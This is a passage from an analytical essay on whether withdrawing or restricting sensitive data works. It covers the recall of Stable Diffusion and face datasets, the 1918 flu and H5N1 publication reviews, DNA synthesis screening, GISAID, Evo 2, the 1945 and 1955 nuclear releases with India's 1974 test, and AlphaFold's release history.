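Cleaning the list did not change the models already trained on the old one, and it has made their history harder to trace. The Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset lists several models as trained on it, including some last updated in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed. Those older models presumably used the original.

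Thiel also wanted the old models withdrawn. According to Fortune (2023), one way was for legitimate platforms to stop offering an early version of Stable Diffusion for download, so that it would disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet". The company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face eight months later, in late August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained.

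The model is still available even on ordinary websites. Other users have put copies on Hugging Face, including one labeled as a mirror of Runway's deleted page. Another page links to a file identical to the original. The file's uploader gives legitimate reasons for keeping it, such as testing old software.

In November 2024, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study on the work of the child-safety group Thorn stated that models based on this version were still the most popular way for offenders in dark web communities to generate such material. Its evidence may date from before Runway removed the model, but offenders who already had a copy would have had no reason to stop using it.

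### Reducing use without ending it

Full recall failed in all these cases. Withdrawal can still reduce use, and the reduction depends on who the users are.

A little evidence suggests that removing the main download page deters casual users. Peng and his colleagues found 21 GitHub projects connected with MS-Celeb-1M, whereas *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four that still used it in December 2022. But the second search used a different method and may have missed some.

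Academics also have to satisfy reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. Kellenberger's *About Datasets* gives similar guidance and names both MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC-ReID, the derivative behind most of the Duke uses in 2020. Authors who think they need withdrawn data must explain why in detail. Researchers need to publish, so these rules give them a strong reason to switch datasets, but the rules don't affect a surveillance company that doesn't publish its work.

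A large company is more likely to worry about the law, because it has money to lose in a lawsuit and its staff may report what it does. LAION-5B gave such companies an unusually strong reason to check their files, since possessing the abuse images is a serious crime in many countries. They had much less reason to check for the face datasets. In online discussions that Peng and his colleagues collected, developers said people commonly ignored non-commercial licences once they had trained a model, partly because it is hard to prove which data a model learned from.

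None of this does much to deter someone who acts in secret and already intends to break the law. Peng and his colleagues addressed their recommendations to willing researchers and explicitly left out malicious users.

Whether a partial reduction is worthwhile also depends on how many misusers it takes to do serious damage. Suppose 1,000 people hold a file, as the blogger estimated for AOL's logs, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing serious harm with it. On average, ten of them will. If withdrawal persuades 900 people to delete their copies, the average falls to one, which is a large improvement when each case harms a different victim. But the chance that at least one person causes harm is

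1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each holder's chance of causing harm and n is the number of holders. It falls only from over 99.99% to 63%. If a single case would be a catastrophe, deleting nine-tenths of the copies is far from enough.

Even this is optimistic, because the people who delete their copies are probably the least likely to misuse them. Announcing a withdrawal can also prompt committed users to make more copies. When the model-sharing site Civitai said in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, its users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported.

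## Pathogen genomes and the bird flu papers

Laboratories can rebuild some viruses from their genomes, so one capable person misusing a genome might be enough to start a pandemic. Scientists also need virus genomes to recognise outbreaks and design vaccines, and have usually published them.

### The 1918 influenza virus

The 1918–1919 influenza pandemic killed 20 million to 50 million people. In 2005 American scientists rebuilt the extinct virus to find out why it had been so deadly. *Nature* published its genome sequence on 6 October, and a day later *Science* published a paper on what the rebuilt virus did to mice, according to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known*.

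US officials had first sent the work to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new panel that advised the government on research that others could misuse. In its first such review, the board unanimously recommended full publication, according to *Between Publishing and Perishing* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. Last-minute objections from government agencies and the health secretary still nearly stopped the papers.

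The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) defended publication by arguing that the findings might point to new drugs and vaccines, and that the techniques were "already accessible to anyone with the will and means" to do similar experiments. The second argument is about marginal risk, and it is a stronger case for publishing the methods than the sequence, because if the techniques were already available, the sequence was one of the few things an attacker still lacked.

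Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that Paul Keim, who later chaired the board, said he wished the board had had more time to consider the 1918 work. He had some regrets about the decision because it influenced later policy.

### Why the board changed its mind about bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild infections rarely get tested. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so.

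In 2011 two teams funded by the NIH showed that bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The government asked the NSABB to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. This would warn health officials that H5N1 could cause a pandemic without giving attackers instructions. The board had never recommended redaction before. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research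 Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that it also had no legal power over the journals.

The editors would consider redaction only if flu researchers and health officials with a real need could still get the full details. The government therefore tried to set up a controlled-access system, but four months later it had not found a workable one, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from the people who were supposed to use them, which the board had never intended.

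The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reasoning on both sides of the vote.

The majority no longer thought that the papers would help anyone do harm in the near future. One author had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, so the majority concluded that neither team had made a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations might help health officials spot dangerous strains in animals. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if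 the United States seemed to be holding back useful health information. The World Health Organization had already advised full publication, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

The six dissenters looked at the same data and concluded that Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the natural strain, which kills people. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

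The dissenters were probably right that the benefits would take time, but delayed benefits still count. The disagreement about danger is harder for outsiders to settle, partly because the board also heard a classified briefing. In a later report, the board conceded that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". The majority still said that Fouchier's paper should leave out information that would enable someone to build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.

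The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, much as it would for a weapons-related export. Both papers came out in 2012.

### Moving the decision earlier

By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had announced his result at a conference. The board concluded that officials should look for such risks at the start of a project. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. According to Epstein, in 2013 the US health department began reviewing certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. A project had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and the virus it created had to be one that could also arise in nature. The rules and their successors covered only government-funded research.

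In November 2012 the NSABB proposed four tests for deciding when to restrict a paper on H5N1:

- The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defences are inadequate.
- A misuser would need little further information and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

The board thought a paper could warrant restriction without meeting all four tests, and that a single test might be decisive. The last two tests resemble Kapoor and colleagues' questions about AI models, since they concern society's defences and what else a misuser needs. However, none of the four covers whether the information is already available elsewhere. The board also suggested that scientists might delay a paper until countermeasures were ready. Such a delay has a clear end point and would be worthwhile even if the information eventually came out.

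Restrictions can also drive researchers away from American funding. Fouchier's 2014 follow-up study stated that the NIH had not funded the work. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) warns that other scientists may avoid American money for fear that the government will block their papers. They would then also escape oversight that depends on that money.

### What a published sequence does not supply

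Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye thought fears about the H5N1 papers were exaggerated because the papers alone would not let most people repeat the work. A methods section summarizes the work and leaves out most of the failures. One team at the J. Craig Venter Institute spent two years failing to move a large piece of DNA into a bacterial cell, but its paper covered the difficulty in two sentences. Even an in-person demonstration may not be enough. Two researchers at the institute did the same procedure side by side with the same chemicals, and one got 2,000 successes while the other got 20. Turning a laboratory result into a weapon is harder still. One Soviet project to do this took 20 years and involved three institutes.

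These examples are good evidence that a beginner working from a paper would probably fail. They are weaker evidence about trained virologists and government laboratories, which already have the skills. The people in these examples were also doing something for the first time, and techniques usually get easier. AI models that help users solve laboratory problems may further reduce the skill needed, which is one reason developers test language models for biological misuse.

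There appears to be no documented case of anyone using the 1918 sequence or the H5N1 papers to attack people. However, a government weapons programme would keep its work secret, and a failed private attempt might go unnoticed. If an altered virus escaped, investigators might struggle to tell it from a natural one or to show that its makers had relied on a particular paper. The lack of documented cases therefore makes it unlikely that anyone has carried out a successful and obvious attack with this information, but it doesn't rule out other attempts.

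Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so governments can regulate these sales even after a sequence is public. In DNA synthesis screening, the company checks who the customer is and whether the order matches a sequence of concern. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal funding, but that a 2025 executive order left the policy uncertain.

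On 5 November 2026 the government issued a firmer policy. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, which must check customers and orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Biosecurity experts welcomed the change but said its coverage was incomplete and its funding uncertain. The policy doesn't apply abroad or to Americans without federal funding, so it may not cover a private group with harmful aims. A Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis providers to screen (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close the gap.

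American rules may have some effect abroad even without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Screening is still far from complete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies to leave attackers unsure which providers might miss an order, so screening also depends partly on keeping some information private.

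### The coronavirus genome and the value of speed

Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai led the group that first openly released the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Edward Holmes, a colleague at the University of Sydney, shared it in an online forum post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), dated 10 January 2020, though some accounts give 11 January. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January without giving a specific reason, according to Science Chronicle's *Shanghai lab, the first to share coronavirus genome sequence, shut down* (2020).

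Vaccine designers began work within a day. They could move quickly because they had already learned from related viruses how to stabilise the protein they wanted the immune system to recognise. According to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), the American company settled the sequence of its vaccine on 13 January, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The dose came 63 days after that decision and 66 days after the genome's release.

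The genome was very valuable because it let vaccine designers start without a sample of the virus. It is less clear how much they gained from its being posted openly. Moderna was working with the NIH, and both would presumably have qualified for controlled access if someone had offered it promptly. On 12 January, other scientists put four more genomes into GISAID, a database open to registered users. If they would have done so anyway, the open posting saved vaccine designers about two days. But it may have prompted the later release, in which case it saved more time. Quartz reported that GISAID's account of who released the genome first is disputed.

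Open release also let people start work without first getting approval for access, which matters when nobody yet knows who will have the useful idea. The added risk was small because the virus was already infecting people and secrecy about its genome would not have stopped that. The 1918 flu virus, by contrast, no longer existed in nature when scientists published its sequence.

### GISAID's registered access

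GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, began in 2008 as a compromise between open archives and secrecy. Some scientists had held back flu sequences because they feared others would publish findings from their data first, as had happened to some genome laboratories. Poorer countries worried that companies would use their data to make vaccines those countries couldn't get. Established public archives allow anonymous downloads and don't protect contributors' rights.

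Anyone can use GISAID for free after giving their identity and accepting its terms. Contributors keep their rights in the data, and users may not share the data outside the platform. GISAID says the average country shares about 90% of its coronavirus sequences only there. This suggests that many contributors prefer to keep some control, though it doesn't prove that these countries would have withheld the data from an open archive. A fully open database may therefore attract less data than one with conditions.

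GISAID's conditions mainly protect contributors and do little for security. It offers equal treatment to all users "irrespective of any scientific credentials", so a potential attacker who gives a name and accepts the terms could presumably get access. But registration leaves a record of who had access and lets the operator revoke it.

GISAID has used that power in disputes that had nothing to do with weapons. In March 2023 it suspended a group of virus researchers while it investigated a complaint about their use of some data, according to an email from GISAID (2023). The complaint came from scientists affiliated with China's disease control agency. Holmes, who had posted the first coronavirus genome, was one of the email's recipients.

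In October 2025 GISAID stopped sending regular updates to several services that track new variants, including Nextstrain, which health agencies use widely. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues that GISAID acted without justification and that a similar interruption early in a pandemic would be devastating. GISAID replied in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* that the users had lost their special data feeds but kept their ordinary access. It accused one user of sharing login details and said another had built a dashboard that let people anonymously download data on more than 17 million viruses.

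GISAID published no audit reports with this reply, so outsiders can't easily judge the accusations. If the accusation about the dashboard is right, registration had failed to keep the data inside the platform. Complaints about the operator also predate this dispute. In Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists described an opaque application process and unexplained interruptions. Users who lose access need some way to appeal. GISAID's compliance board heard one developer's appeal, but the board is part of GISAID. Some scientists have started Pathoplexus, an open-source alternative.

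### Leaving viruses out of an AI model

Developers of biological AI models have tried to publish a model while holding back some of the data that would make it dangerous. Evo 2 works much like a language model, but its developers trained it on DNA instead of text. They used 9 trillion DNA letters from many forms of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), and released the model openly. Other scientists have since developed a related model that accounts for how DNA folds inside a cell, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

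The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They then checked that the omission had worked. According to ScienceBlog, the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses.

That check covered only the model as released. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later test, further training on the kind of data the developers had left out restored some of the missing ability. For an open model, leaving out data therefore works best when the data are also hard to get elsewhere, but much viral data is already public. Voluntary omission also depends on each developer's judgement. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data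 were risky and had to guess.

### Grading data by hazard

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new pathogen data into five levels by how much each type might help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. Level 0 would contain the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Level 1 would cover the genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Higher levels would cover data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. Level 4 would cover data on viruses altered to be more dangerous than natural ones, which would probably have included the H5N1 papers' results.

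The strictest controls would keep data inside secure computing environments. Approved researchers would send in their code, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The US government couldn't set up this sort of controlled access in time for the H5N1 papers. Health researchers already use such environments, but their security depends heavily on the final check. In 2026, UK Biobank users apparently smuggled out participants' records by passing them off as results. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers to take out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

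Restricting a small amount of data might allow developers to release the weights of more models, because they have less reason to keep weights private if outsiders can't get the data needed to make a model dangerous. That argument depends on identifying the right data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the restrictions would fail unless they covered far more data. Yassif, writing for NTI, also considers it an open question how broad such controls need to be.

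More than 100 researchers have backed controls on the riskiest data, but these controls could delay the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) objects that nobody knew in January 2020 how serious COVID-19 would become, so a panel might have spent weeks deciding whether the exception applied. Regulators could avoid that wait by exempting every newly discovered natural virus until a panel decided otherwise. Vaccine designers would then get a new virus's genome at once, but some of the most sensitive measurements of how it infects people could also become public before anyone assessed them.

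## Nuclear science released in 1945 and 1955

Lists of famous scientific releases mostly include ones that went well, so they tend to leave out nuclear science. The US government published an outline of its atomic bomb project in August 1945 and released much of what it knew about reactors in 1955. India's programme that led to its 1974 nuclear explosion used foreign equipment and training from the 1955 release. Because India received much more than published papers, its case helps to separate the effects of knowledge from those of equipment.

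### The Smyth Report

Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the official account of the bomb project in the spring of 1945 while War Department guards sat in the corridor, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, released it on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The government sold copies to the public, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) notes.

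Smyth described the secret laboratories and factories, the physics of fission, and which methods of making bomb material had worked. Groves kept the details secret but thought people could easily piece together the outline from newspapers. Some critics replied that the outline was the valuable part, because it showed newcomers where to start and they could work out the details as they went.

The project's civilian scientists wanted citizens to know enough to take part in decisions about atomic weapons. The army wanted to limit what those scientists could discuss. They could talk about anything in the report but had to keep quiet about the rest. According to the Nuclear Museum, the historian Alex Wellerstein sees a tension between openness and secrecy in the result.

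The army had printed only about 1,000 copies of the report's first edition when officials tried to withdraw one sentence, and they failed. The sentence described an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the American production reactors, and officials removed it before the next edition came out in September. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish found it, word for word, in the Russian translation, although the Soviet translators had worked mainly from the later edition. The British edition had kept it too.

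It is much less clear that the report hastened the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949. The Soviet Union also had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the American bomb, who could supply details that Groves had held back. Until 1995 the public knew of two, and *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) investigated a fourth. The Soviet Union also had good nuclear physicists, and a RAND study by Kramish and Melville Ruggles found that they had started atomic work at about the same time as the Americans, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*.

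The report therefore probably had little marginal effect. It may still have been useful, because officials could give a published book to engineers they would not have trusted with stolen documents. The translation circulated so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, by his own account, read it in a prison camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates.

### Atoms for Peace and the Geneva conference

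In 1946 Congress made the American nuclear programme secret, including its industrial uses. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs, and American officials expected Moscow to start offering other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. That December President Eisenhower announced the policy of sharing civil nuclear technology that became known as Atoms for Peace. A 1954 law allowed American companies to export nuclear technology and materials to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The government also declassified hundreds of studies and opened a school for foreign scientists.

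Many of these studies came out at a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, to which 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). French scientists explained how to extract plutonium, which can be used in reactors or bombs, from used reactor fuel. The newspaper report *Industrial Use of Atom* described how the American delegation startled the others by handing over eight volumes of technical plans and data. Two days later, Soviet delegates released measurements that both sides had kept secret, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets*.

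In *Assessment of the First Conference*, Whitmann considered the renewed contact between Eastern and Western scientists the conference's outstanding feature. He had been its secretary-general, so he was hardly neutral, but many scientists had expected propaganda instead. The economic benefit of publication is harder to judge, and there appears to be no estimate of it. By 2016, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but most relied on imported reactors and fuel, and suppliers could have given them the necessary information under contract.

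### India's path to the 1974 test

India had a nuclear research institute before these releases. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the Geneva conference, had proposed the institute in 1944 and became its first director. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and at about the same time the United States agreed to provide the heavy water the reactor needed.

India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The Canadian agreement included only minimal safeguards (inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in civil use). The American sale had none, according to *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010). The reactor started up in 1960.

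More than a thousand Indian scientists also took part in American nuclear energy research between 1955 and 1974, and an American company helped design the plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Weiss argues that all this help surely brought an Indian weapon closer. Homi Sethna, one of the weapons programme's main architects, called the first cooperation agreement "the bedrock on which our nuclear programme has been built".

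American officials had some warning. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired a government advisory committee on atomic energy, told the State Department that without effective controls even India "would go into the weapons business" once it could make plutonium. After China's first nuclear test, in 1964, Bhabha persuaded India's prime minister to pursue a "peaceful nuclear explosive", supposedly for civil uses. The United States told India in 1970 that it would not regard such an explosion as a peaceful use of plutonium from the reactor. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable, records that India disagreed with this interpretation.

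On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor (National Security Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011). Raja Ramanna, who helped lead the work, admitted in 1997 that the test "was not all that peaceful".

India needed the reactor, the heavy water and the separation plant to produce the plutonium, and published papers could not replace them. The papers may have helped with the plant, and training probably made everything easier. Dozens of other governments could read the same papers, but as with the bird flu experiments, readers also needed skills and equipment. India might eventually have built a suitable reactor by itself, so foreign help may have affected when the test happened more than whether it did.

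The terms of the help seem to have mattered more than the amount. Between 1954 and 1974 the United States gave India more than $93 million in Atoms for Peace loans and grants, three-quarters of which went to a power station at Tarapur. American officials told Bhabha in 1955 that they would consider selling India a power reactor only if the country accepted international safeguards. The plutonium for the test came from the research reactor, which had much weaker safeguards.

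After the test, Canada stopped supplying India with reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union took over as a supplier. India kept its plutonium and its trained scientists, and the Canadian reactor ran until 2010. Later restrictions slowed India's nuclear power programme for decades but did not end its weapons work, and India tested five more devices in 1998.

### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons?

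*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines whether India was typical, using data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, and case studies of India and Pakistan supported the statistics.

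Several critics responded in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Any such comparison has a selection problem. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil help, and a rich industrial country is better able both to run reactors and to build weapons. Either could produce a link between civil help and weapons even if the help had no effect.

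Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, tried to address both problems in a narrower study of nuclear power programmes. He recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, then checked whether it began seeking weapons the following year. The order matters because France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they started weapons programmes.

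| Country's power reactors | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Operating | 592 | 0.17% |

Countries with a reactor finished or under construction were more than twice as likely as the rest to start a weapons programme. But if only finished reactors count, countries with one were slightly less likely than the rest to start a programme. The definition matters this much because the percentages are based on very few weapons programmes: 0.51% of 780 is four, and 0.17% of 592 is one.

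Miller then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant:

log(odds of starting a weapons programme) = a + b × (1 with a power programme, otherwise 0) + (effects of other factors)

Before adjustment for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of seeking nuclear weapons were about 2.7 times as high for countries with a power programme (a coefficient of 1.0). Dropping Iran, whose power programme was dormant when it began seeking weapons, reduced this ratio to about 2.1. Adjusting for wealth and industrial capacity reduced it from 2.7 to 1.4, which was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24.

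If the estimate of 1.4 is right, a country with a 0.20% yearly chance of starting a weapons programme would have a 0.28% chance with nuclear power. Over 30 years, its total chance would be about 8% instead of about 6%. But the data cannot rule out a larger effect or none. The estimated effect was negative in seven of the nine versions of the analysis, which used different measures and controls.

Power programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. By Miller's count, four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had a power programme succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that had none (37.5%). Counting North Korea, a doubtful case, among the countries with a power programme would change the success rates to 50% and 28.5%.

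These results do not refute Fuhrmann's, because the two studies measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, such as the one that made India's plutonium. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examined another kind of help, sensitive transfers, which include bomb designs and technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Miller cites Kroenig's work as linking these transfers to the spread of weapons.

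None of these studies measures the effect of publication. An agreement can include equipment, materials and training, so its effect cannot be attributed to knowledge alone. The Geneva papers became available to every country at once, so there is no comparison group without them. India's history is good evidence that civil nuclear help can contribute to a bomb, but the size of the average effect is uncertain.

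### Controlling materials after the knowledge had spread

Governments could still control who received reactors, fuel and plants for separating plutonium after reactor science became public. In October 1955, soon after the conference and after technical talks in Geneva with the Russians and others, American officials still believed that power reactors could be controlled "in the right circumstances", according to the memo *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955).

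The IAEA, which opened in 1957, was supposed to do much of this work. Its inspectors check a country's records against the material in its declared facilities to see whether any is missing. The United States had also wanted the agency to limit how much plutonium each country could keep. India and the Soviet Union opposed the limit, and countries kept all the plutonium they made.

Controls became stricter after India's test. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required most members to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civil technology. India had refused to sign. O'Mahoney (2020) finds that the test spurred the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada to act, and countries that had delayed ratifying it, including Italy, Japan and South Korea, did so within two years.

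In 1978 the United States began requiring its nuclear customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The other main suppliers adopted the same rule in the early 1990s. The rule would have covered the reactor India had used.

Suppliers had leverage because few countries could make what their customers needed. When Miller was writing, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor, and companies from five countries built most reactors. A country that diverted nuclear material to weapons risked losing its fuel supply, and foreign intelligence agencies could monitor its reactors. Miller suggests that these pressures offset the technical help that a power programme gives to weapons work, which would explain his results. If so, the link between nuclear power and weapons is weak partly because of the controls,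 so its weakness doesn't show that sharing the technology without them would have been safe. Some people hope computing power could provide a control point for AI similar to the supply of reactors and fuel.

The Arms Control Association credits safeguards and related measures with stopping military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Pakistan built a bomb even though American pressure had disrupted its attempt to import a plutonium separation plant.

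Trade controls also work less well once a country can make the equipment itself. Miller cites research showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own uranium enrichment machines, without a reactor and with little for outsiders to detect. In 1983 the CIA could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq and thought one would depend on importing a large reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a simple weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its programme. CNAS (2026), an American security research organisation, judges that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful so far, but sees new reasons to doubt this will last.

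## AlphaFold: protein predictions and the models behind them

Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs have shared their models for the same scientific problem to different degrees. DeepMind published the weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, along with more than 200 million of its predictions. It withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3 for six months and then gave them only to academics. Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, has a model stronger than AlphaFold 3 but has released only a report on its performance.

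### What AlphaFold learned from open data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Scientists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA. Working out the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Scientists have sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins but have worked out the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them by experiment.

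AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, partly by comparing the protein with its relatives in other organisms. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, as Lytras, Ghafari and Grove (2026) explain in *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI Structure*. Together, many such pairs rule out most possible shapes.

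The model learned how these patterns relate to shape from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive started in the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, scientists have had to deposit a structure there before publishing a paper on it. The archive now covers about 130,000 different proteins. At $100,000 each, that is about $13 billion of laboratory work, which DeepMind could use without paying.

Experimental structures also provided a fair test of predictions. Every two years, scientists who had solved new structures withheld them while competing teams tried to predict them. The winners' average scores rarely passed 40 out of 100 until 2016. DeepMind scored nearly 60 in 2018 and nearly 90 in 2020, about the level at which the judges considered a prediction as good as an experimental structure.

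People who deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank in the 1970s could hardly have foreseen that the data would be used to train AlphaFold. A survey of the archive's value to its users, like those done for Landsat, would have missed this use. The archive's openness also let DeepMind's spin-off build a closed product on public data, as Celera did with the human genome.

### From open weights to a closed model

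| Date | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | AlphaFold 2 code and weights, with about 365,000 predictions | Public download |
| December 2021 | 560,000 more predictions | Public download |
| July 2022 | Predictions for over 200 million proteins | Public download |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Free website for non-commercial use |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code and weights | Code for non-commercial use, weights for approved academics |
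| February 2026 | Report on Isomorphic's model, IsoDDE | No public access to the model |

AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs, which makes it more useful to drug companies. When DeepMind and Isomorphic announced it on 8 May 2024, *Nature* published their paper without the code. DeepMind said offering the model only through a website balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

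Scientists objected that they could not check the results. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, helped write a protest letter and submitted it to *Nature* on 14 May. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024) reported the letter's complaint that the paper came without code "or even executables", meaning a program others could at least run. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed, GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reported. Some critics also accused the journal of relaxing its standards for a large company.

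DeepMind quickly promised to release the model within six months, and did so on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to fill in a form to get the weights. Approval took two or three days, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). The terms also barred commercial use of the model's predictions, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported. This was controlled access, with conditions that mainly protected Isomorphic's business.

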